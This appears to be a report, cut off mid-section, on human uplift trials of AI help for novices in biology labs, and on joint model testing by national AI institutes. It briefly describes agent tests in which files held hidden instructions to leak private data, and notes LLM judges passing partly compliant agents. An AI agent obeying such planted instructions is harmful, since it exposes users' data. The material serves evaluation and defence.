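# Human Uplift Trials Run Jointly by National AI Safety Institutes

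## What is a human uplift trial, and what have single-country trials found?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that compares two groups doing the same task, one with an AI system and one without. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups, stated in percentage points or as a ratio. If 30% of the people with the AI succeed and 20% of the people without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 times. In AI safety, the term mostly comes up in biology and chemistry, where governments and AI companies want to know whether a large language model (LLM) could give someone without scientific training real help towards making a weapon.

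Testing the models alone doesn't answer that question. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But specialists wrote those questions, using technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and even a correct answer has to be carried out by someone without training.

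Several governments have a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. One proposal is that they run uplift trials together on biological and chemical tasks, pooling participants, expert graders and models, so that several governments get stronger evidence and own it jointly. No such joint trial was publicly known as of mid-2026. The few separate studies that exist seem at first to contradict each other.

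### How the largest public trial worked

The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the design and results.

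In this wet-lab trial, participants did physical laboratory work rather than answering questions or planning on a computer. The tasks together modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials in place of dangerous ones. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate. A warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid preceded them, and an exercise in measuring RNA followed. Participants received a goal for each task and free use of an equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no lessons on the equipment. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial was designed this way to imitate the situation of a beginner who has nobody to ask.

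The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM arm and 76 to the control arm. Participants in a control arm do not have the AI system but normally have ordinary internet access, as they did here. Anyone contemplating misuse already has search engines, YouTube and open scientific journals, so the policy question is what an LLM adds to those. A trial against a control group with no resources at all would show a larger effect but would not answer that question. The researchers blocked LLMs for the control arm at the device and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now display, and let participants read discussion forums but not post in them. Four of the 76 later reported occasionally using AI tools for study help, and excluding them changed no conclusion.

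The LLM arm had the same internet access plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them freely. Two features of the design bear on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, settings or user training. All participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to an arm. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, which removed one obvious reason why an LLM might fail to help. The set of available models changed during the trial. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 was added four days before the end.

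A trial's primary endpoint is the one outcome, fixed in advance, on which its main conclusion rests. With five tasks, many intermediate steps and several ways of counting time and attempts, a researcher who chose the headline result afterwards could nearly always find one suggesting that the AI helped, or that it didn't. In the Cambridge trial, the primary endpoint was completion of all three core tasks because, as Active Site explained, failure at any one of them would mean failure to make a virus.

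Researchers preregister a trial by publishing or depositing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so that others can check whether they followed the plan. Hong and colleagues registered their eight-week trial before participants began, and registered the detailed statistical plan while it was under way, before anyone working on the analysis knew which participants were in which arm. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. After the laboratory work ended, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material they had handed out made the original mark unrealistic.

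A change like that would be alarming if the people who made it knew which arm would gain. It is tolerable because grading was blinded, meaning that the people scoring the samples did not know which arm a participant was in. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two coordinators with no part in the design, grading or analysis collected the samples, and staff assessed them in batches that mixed the two arms. Most of the pass marks were instrument readings, such as the share of living cells in a sample, which left graders little room for opinion. Participants could not be blinded, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. Some of any measured difference might therefore come from people trying harder, or giving up sooner, because they knew whether they had one.

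### What the novices in Cambridge achieved

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift was about minus 1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Far fewer people finished than the trial's designers had planned for, which left only nine successes and too little statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). The result therefore doesn't prove that the models were useless.

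In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the sequence. They overestimated the beginners in both groups, especially those in the LLM group.

Active Site attributed the low rates to multiplication, reasoning that the chance of passing three tasks is the product of the chances of passing each. This explains only part of the result. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the published rates for the individual tasks would imply that about 1% of the control arm and 2% of the LLM arm completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher, so success must have clustered in a few able people who did well at whatever they tried. The tasks were also linked, because nobody could attempt virus production without first growing cells. An endpoint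 decided by a few talented people is a poor measure of what a chatbot adds for everyone else.

Among the individual tasks, cell culture provides the trial's best evidence that an LLM helped people with hands-on work. In the LLM arm, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the control arm, an uplift of 13.5 percentage points, or 1.25 times. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and met the threshold. People with LLMs also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. These results call for some caution, because the comparison of diligent attenders drops people after random assignment, and because cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes that the researchers tested without correcting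 for the number of tests.

The differences on the other tasks were small. The LLM arm did better in liquid handling (82% against 78%), virus production (18% against 12%) and RNA measurement (10% against 7%), and worse in DNA assembly (16% against 18%).

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and personal skill. It estimated that people with an LLM would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as people without one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if one accepts the model and its starting assumptions.) The model also gave a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered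 one. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part, because it suggests that an effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely for novices doing tasks like these with mid-2025 models.

Hong and colleagues also tracked how far each participant got. The share of participants who completed a given step was higher in the LLM group than in the control group for 21 of the 22 monitored steps, all except the final completion of DNA assembly. They lean towards interpreting this as uplift that an eight-week trial was too short to turn into finished work. Records of what participants did suggest a less favourable interpretation for at least one task. In DNA assembly, which requires analysing genetic sequences, the LLM group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but did not request the correct materials more often. The chat transcripts help explain why. Participants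 got good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

Between the second and the eighth week, participants with LLMs came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that an LLM would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Laboratory technique may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

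Poor elicitation could also explain some of the weak result. LLM use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) per person. Several of the tasks depend on what cells or equipment look like, yet 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, so encouraging people to ask more questions may not help much.

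The trial's stated limits could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate what novices can do with an LLM. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find and set up, and they split the workflow into separate and partly simplified exercises. Success in Cambridge therefore falls well short of an ability to make a virus alone. But a text-based adviser might help most with planning and procurement, and the trial could not measure uplift at those stages. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt and when, with some tasks locked until they had passed others, so differences on individual tasks isolate the LLM's effect less cleanly than the primary endpoint does. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as the worst case for the best available systems.

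### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government facility, had already run a similar but much smaller trial. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly split them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The task was a common three-day procedure in which harmless bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it.

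On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the count was four to three, and laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the control group. With only ten people, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least as favourable to the AI about one time in four. The researchers called the study a pilot and claimed no statistical significance. They also helped participants who got stuck, which made the task easier for everyone and probably reduced any difference between the groups.

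The pilot is more valuable for what it taught about choosing a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that a good uplift task must have high resolution, meaning that almost nobody in the control arm can complete it, and they found their own task too easy. The Cambridge trial's core sequence met that standard but was too hard, since almost nobody completed it even with an LLM. A task reveals uplift only if most people can't complete it without the AI and a fair number can with it, and researchers cannot know whether a task meets both conditions until they have watched novices try it.

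They also saw errors that no written test would have exposed. In an early version of the study, volunteers used ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The final version used text prompts and ChatGPT o1, which seemed to fix the problem, but people then complained that reading the long answers slowed the experiment down.

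### Studies at a computer

Measured uplift is much larger on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and design problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study was a joint project of Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

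The interval is for an odds ratio, and odds are not the same as probabilities. A 20% chance of success, for example, corresponds to odds of one to four. Zhang and colleagues also gave the adjusted accuracies, which were about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them. LLM users were therefore roughly three and a half times as accurate, an uplift of about 12 percentage points. The effect is still large, and it appeared on seven of the eight sets of problems. On a test of practical virology, for instance, novices with LLMs scored 0.277 and the controls scored 0.051. Human experts without LLMs scored 0.222, but the comparison is uneven because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much longer.

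On the eighth set the two groups did about equally well. There the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper on which the problem rested, and this may be the most instructive result in the study. Zhang and colleagues suspected that handing over the paper turned a search for literature into an exercise in reading. If so, a good part of what the LLMs contributed elsewhere was finding the right source in the first place. (An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models also muddied the results on this set, so the inference is tentative.)

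Ten participants without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, did the coding problems. Most of them attempted only one problem, either with or without LLMs. Some people in both groups had tested language models before, so although the participants were novices in biology, they were not necessarily new to using LLMs. Even so, LLMs working alone often outperformed the people using them, which suggests that participants left much of the models' ability unused.

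Unlike the Cambridge researchers, Zhang and colleagues did not report switching off the models' safety filters. They found that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A lack of complaints is a weak measure of how well safeguards work, particularly among paid participants in a sanctioned study, but it makes it unlikely that refusals lowered the results much.

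The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that people without expertise who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This means they were almost five times as likely to succeed only if feasible protocols were very rare in the control group. If 20% of the control group succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as many. If 50% of the control group succeeded, it would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. The institute did not publish the success rate in either group or the number of participants, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

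The institute scores the feasibility of protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It had people carry out a selection of protocols in a real laboratory to validate the scores. Scoring protocols is a stronger test than a written exam, but it still measures the quality of a plan, which participants did not have to carry out.

The UK AI Security Institute has said less about physical work. It reported that in its internal studies, novices with an LLM could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not establish uplift, because the institute gave no success rate for people without an LLM, and five people in the Cambridge control arm completed the whole core sequence without one. The second differs from the Cambridge finding that heavier use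 did not significantly predict success in cell culture. Both findings about usage could mislead, since people choose how much to use a model, and those who are more motivated or capable may both ask more and succeed more. The institute says it aims to publish more of this work.

### Why the results do not add up to one answer

| Study | Task | Participants | AI systems | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
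|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks, eight weeks | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Mid-2025 models from three companies | Completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One three-day laboratory procedure | 10 employees of a research laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | Completed at first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and design problems on a computer | 57 novices, some experienced with LLMs | Several 2025 models | Accuracy of answers | Just over 17% | About 5% |
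| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a laboratory protocol | Non-experts | Leading models | Protocol judged feasible | Odds 4.7 times higher | Baseline |

Expressed as ratios, the trials' results range from no effect to a four- or fivefold increase in a novice's ability. Part of this conflict comes from how researchers express uplift. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about 12 percentage points, and the gain in cell culture in Cambridge was 13.5 points. The first became "four times" and the second 1.25 times because the control groups started at about 5% and 55%, respectively. This comparison is rough, since one percentage counts correct answers and the other counts people who succeeded.

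Most of the conflict between the written and laboratory results is real. An LLM produces text, which on a written test is close to the finished product. In the laboratory, someone has to understand the text, trust it to the right degree and carry it out, and some of the benefit can be lost at each stage. This explanation fits all four studies, which found large effects on answering and planning, a moderate effect on the laboratory task where step-by-step instructions help most, and no detectable effect on the whole sequence. Other explanations also fit. The participants who worked at a computer included people who test language models for a living, whereas the Cambridge novices had a four-hour course. The Cambridge endpoint was also so hard that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Separating these explanations would require giving the same people, with the same models, both a written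 and a physical version of one task, and no published study has done this.

Averaging the results would therefore not give a meaningful number. Pooling works when several trials estimate the same quantity. The Cambridge researchers assumed this, allowing for some differences, when they combined five tasks done by the same people in the same building. The accuracy of an answer to a virology question and the share of undergraduates who made a virus in eight weeks are different quantities, so more data on one will not make an estimate of the other more precise.

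If a government waits for separate studies to accumulate, the trials will be even harder to compare because they will also differ in the age of the AI models they tested. All the figures in the table come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and as of October 2026 no public wet-lab trial of novices had used a 2026 model. The Cambridge trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the models it tested were no longer the best available.

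### Why governments might want a trial in common

Conflicting results like these are tolerable for many purposes. A company deciding how strong to make its filters, for example, can look at the most worrying study and err on the side of caution. The conflict is a much bigger problem for governments considering a conditional halt, an agreement to stop training more capable models if specified evidence of danger appears. A halt would be very expensive for countries with large AI industries, and each party would have a reason to prefer the study that suited it. A party could accurately cite the primary endpoint from Cambridge if it wanted to continue training, or the British odds ratio if it wanted to stop.

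Each study also gives a reluctant government grounds for discounting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the Cambridge trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers state that funders had no authority over the design, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise, but a foreign ministry could easily object to the connection. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory belonging to one of the interested governments. The British institute sensibly withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so other governments have to trust its account of them. A trial would be harder to dismiss if several governments had agreed on its task, primary endpoint and models before anyone knew the result.

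There is a little evidence that shared results bring people's views closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the Cambridge trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. After seeing the real results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range. Forecasters have no industries to protect, and the exercise cannot separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing colleagues' forecasts. But it does show that a single trial can give people who initially disagreed widely a common reference point.

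Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that a consortium might run the large trials that no single laboratory can easily afford. They thought researchers should use these trials mainly to describe how AI changes what novices do, because people and settings vary too much for a verdict of "uplift" or "no uplift" to mean much. They could take that position partly because, as they saw it, no regulator currently needs a single go or no-go answer from an uplift study. Governments that had signed a conditional halt would need such an answer, and they would have to agree on the number that triggers the halt before the trial began.

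## What have the national institutes tested together so far?

If governments ran a joint uplift trial, the Network would be the natural place to organise it, because its members have already tested AI models together three times. They have never tested people together, but these exercises are still the best evidence of how well the institutes can follow a common method and where such a method tends to fail.

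### Who belongs to the Network

The Network began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through a national AI institute, and the rest through another government office. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) coordinates the Network in 2026.

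When the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name in December 2025, they also changed how they described their purpose. Their February 2026 statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, presents the Network as having refocused on the science of evaluation. An uplift trial would fit that purpose because it is a measurement, but a joint verdict that some model is too dangerous to build on might not.

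China, the main rival of the US in advanced AI, is not a member of the Network, and a conditional halt would mean little without China. The Network does not look easy for China to join. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes American aims in the Network. They include reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Chinese officials could therefore discount a Network trial as a rival's study, however well the members ran it. In principle, the members could invite Chinese researchers into a single trial without admitting China to the Network.

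| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot of joint testing | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: fraud and data leaks; cybersecurity |
| Leading institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK | Singapore; UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
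| US role | Joint leader | Input and analysis on cybersecurity | Not listed |

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024 as a rehearsal. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their technical staff met every week. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the institutes knew that at least two of their three public benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but used them anyway because they wanted to learn about the testing process rather than the model.

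On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, though the three institutes should have got nearly identical scores. All of them showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the discrepancy to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart, too far for their stated margins (0.6 and 0.5 points) to overlap.

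The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave the model basic ones. These differences in elicitation, not mistakes, had moved the same model's score by up to nine points. For comparison, the largest gain from LLM access on any one task in the Cambridge trial was 13.5 percentage points. The two measures are different, but if the sites in a joint trial trained their participants unequally well, the organisers could easily mistake a difference in training for a difference between countries.

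Only the US ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had given all its worked examples in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. They also discussed preregistering future tests and agreeing beforehand on how to report negative results, both of which an uplift trial would need.

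### Ten languages in Paris

For the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the members tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. They took questions on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) from three existing benchmarks, and translated or checked them in ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. This produced 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, an LLM graded the answers, and each member's experts then reviewed those in their own languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

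The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. People who spoke the languages were less satisfied. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported mismatches between the automated grader and the human reviewers in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, but the summary doesn't include rates. The human reviews were also an imperfect standard. Some languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and even reviewers working in the same language could interpret the criteria differently, despite detailed guides and long discussion.

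The UK led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large. It ran 40 tasks from the public benchmark Cybench in two languages, with ten attempts at each, and 13,000 prompts from a benchmark France had built for internal use, also ten times each. Other members then analysed the records. This time all the members had agreed on prompts and software before starting, and they reported that this saved time reconciling results. The use of the French benchmark also sets a small precedent for a joint trial, since one government ran another's test material on behalf of the group.

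### Agents, and the models that judged them

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest that members had run, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. It dealt with agents, which are LLMs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In the strand led by Singapore, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.

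Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, or a missing detail that the agent needed to act safely. Six institutes translated the tasks and the code of the simulated tools. This was harder than expected because a name changed in a task also had to be changed in every tool that referred to it, and some tools failed when it wasn't.

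*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for the larger agent, a closed model, and 23% for the smaller, open one. These figures measure competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each figure came from a single run, in which two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

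Two more LLMs judged the agents' behaviour from the full record of each agent's actions, and human annotators judged the same records. On average, the better judge's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the human ones in about 23% of cases, and the weaker judge's in about 28%. In the worst language, the weaker judge's verdicts differed in 41% of cases. These results are poorer than they sound, because the agents passed only about 35% of tasks overall. A judge that failed every record would therefore have differed from the humans in roughly 35% of cases.

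In most languages, the judges were also more lenient than the human annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In a typical disagreement, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

Such leniency could distort an uplift trial that used LLMs to grade written plans. Participants with an LLM will often submit text that it partly wrote, so a grader that scores fluent text too generously would favour the LLM arm. Current models might do better, since the judges in this exercise were 2025 models or older and marking a plan against an expert's rubric may be easier than following an agent's actions. Organisers would have to check this by having human experts mark a sample of responses to the trial's own tasks.

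Singapore improved the human grading after the Paris exercise. It kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid swaying the annotators, but they could still consult the verdicts, so the grading was not blinded. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations in English. For the other languages, institutes annotated those in which they had expertise. An apparent difference between two languages might therefore have come from the use of different graders. A joint trial would have the same problem if each country graded only its own participants.

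The British-led strand returned to cybersecurity. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more open models on two public benchmarks. They first ran the same baseline tests at agreed settings to make sure that their systems were consistent. Each team then varied different settings, such as the tools available to the agent or how long it could keep working. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. The agents had run into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but UK AISI noted that the faults may have lowered the scores.

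### Did the United States take part?

The US helped lead the pilot but played a smaller part afterwards. For the second exercise, the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members but not the US. That page describes only the language tests, so it is compatible with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' account, which names the US among those that gave input and analysis on the cybersecurity tests.

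The US was apparently the only member that did not take part in the third exercise. It is missing from both published lists of participants, and neither list includes a reason. The US was still a member of the Network and hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Its absence from the exercise is awkward for anyone who wants a joint uplift trial, because the three companies whose models the Cambridge novices used are all American-owned.

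No fourth exercise was publicly known as of October 2026. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's account of that meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), mentions further guidance on testing agents as the next step but no new round of joint tests.

### What would carry over to a trial with people

A joint trial could reuse a good deal of this work. Every site could run the same short baseline task before the main trial, as the cybersecurity teams did, so that the organisers can find and correct differences in set-up. One institute could write the grading guide and others could check its marks. The cybersecurity teams also analysed their results with HiBayES, a statistical framework for grouped data, such as repeated attempts at the same task. It could also suit a joint trial, where participants are grouped by site.

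But the exercises were easier to correct than a human trial would be. When Singapore's maths score looked wrong, the institute corrected its code and ran the test again. Nobody can repeat eight weeks of laboratory work with the same participants, because they would no longer be novices. In 2024 the institutes could fix errors after a test, but in a human trial they would have to find them beforehand, in a rehearsal at each site.

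The institutes also knew that they were testing the same thing, since three teams can download identical copies of Llama. Uplift trials can't use identical groups of people in each country. Students in Nairobi and Tokyo will differ in schooling, experience with LLMs, and how useful the internet in their language is for learning laboratory work. The quality of online material affects the control arm's results, so measured uplift could differ between the two countries even if participants with the AI did equally well in both.

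The material was also much easier to share, because most of the tasks were public and none of the exercises examined biological or chemical weapons risks. The language and agent tests examined models with their safeguards in place, whereas the Cambridge trial ran models without their safety classifiers, which requires the companies' cooperation.

The biggest difference is probably the stakes. In Paris the members stated that nobody should read the results as showing whether a system was unsafe or fit for release, and in the third exercise they withheld the models' names. This was reasonable for work on methods, but it means the institutes have never had to agree on a finding that went against the interests of one of their governments.

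### Uplift studies in the Network's guidance

The consensus statement of February 2026 contains several principles that a trial protocol would need: evaluators should set their objective before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and estimate uncertainty. The members left open how much to disclose when details of a test might help someone misuse a model. The designers of a biological trial would have to decide this early.

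In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers only tests in which software, often using another LLM, grades a model's answers. It excludes human uplift studies, several other kinds of test, and the interpretation of results, though future Network publications may address these. For advice on designing uplift studies, it refers readers to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, by the research organisation RAND. The members chose automated tests because new outside evaluators will probably run those first, so readers can infer little from the omission about how much the members value uplift studies.

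One of its rules would transfer well to a joint trial. Evaluators should always score results the same way, but they may vary how they draw out a model's performance to find the best it can do. In a trial with people, every country would use the same rubric and marking standard, but each site would have some freedom in how it trains its participants. The nine-point gap in the pilot suggests how much that freedom could affect the results. A trial whose result might trigger a halt should probably allow very little of it.

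Some advice from the French institute fits such a trial even better. In a paper that UK AISI summarised, the institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change the next step.

### New national projects

Two announcements in October 2026 concerned the same subject, though neither involves a joint trial. On 24 October the UK government introduced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly as computing, credits for using their models and privileged access to them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use AI to strengthen British resilience to biological threats, starting with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of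 vaccines and treatments. The announcement gives the lab no role in uplift trials.

The lab could still become useful to a joint trial, because it will have both biologists and access to the strongest models, and its broader remit includes understanding biological risks that AI creates. But if it hosted a British site, two of the companies under test would be among its main backers. Foreign governments could then raise the same objection to industry funding that the Cambridge trial invites.

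The US institute, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked with Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale's research lead described it as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get from an LLM. DualChem tests models rather than people, so it is not an uplift trial. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly.

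### Who has asked the institutes to run uplift trials

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Cambridge trial, made the more direct proposal in his post for METR. He wants randomised trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later, alongside the quick benchmark tests companies can run on every new model. The trials would help show whether the benchmark results are a good guide to what people can do. He suggests that companies could pool money to fund the trials, or that AI safety institutes could run them, though he does not ask institutes from several countries to run one together. He also hopes that governments will empower the institutes to arrange more partnerships between public bodies and companies.

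Righetti's account of the costs is still relevant to a joint trial. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, between his figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), and most of the cost was fixed. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti concludes that the field should pool its efforts in dedicated teams. In a joint trial, a shared protocol and an experienced central team would help countries that couldn't design a trial alone, but five sites would need five competent teams to run their laboratories, and such people are already scarce.

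The twice-yearly schedule also assumes, as Righetti acknowledges, that companies can partly reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, a company that hosts the model on its own servers can tighten the filters. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so a trial of an open model that starts after release will produce its results too late.

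In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) mainly want the institutes to provide infrastructure. They reviewed nine public evaluations of LLMs on harmful tasks and found that only one had published its data and four did not give the number of participants. They propose that national institutes host a secure preregistration service, where researchers would deposit protocols too sensitive to publish and independent reviewers would examine the methods before anyone collected data.

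The institutes would also keep secure registers of results and combine data from different developers to find trends. They would maintain shared models that forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Human trials would then be used only for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift crosses a set threshold. Developers would do much of the experimental work, in partnership with the institutes where possible.

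Governments could set up such registers sooner than a joint trial. The registers would make it harder to hide inconvenient results, but the studies could still measure different things. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio and argue that this allows comparison between tasks. In the single-country trials, however, similar percentage-point gains corresponded to very different ratios.

The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds and someone with the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but a small trial could easily produce this result by chance. If 5% of novices can do a task unaided, a control arm of 30 novices will have no successes about one time in five.

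They want each trial to be large enough to have at least 95% statistical power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift, because missing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm.

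## How much statistical power would pooling countries add?

A single country can already run a trial with 95% power to detect a fivefold uplift. In the Cambridge trial, 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence. A fivefold uplift would have meant 33% in the LLM arm, which a trial of 153 people would almost certainly have detected. A trial of that size would probably have missed a doubling, so pooling countries is mainly worth considering for smaller effects. Pooling would add less power than the number of extra participants suggests, though, because the true uplift may differ from country to country.

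### Why the Cambridge trial fell short of its plan

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have 90% power. They assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete all three core tasks, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm. They recruited slightly more than that, but the actual success rates did not match their assumptions.

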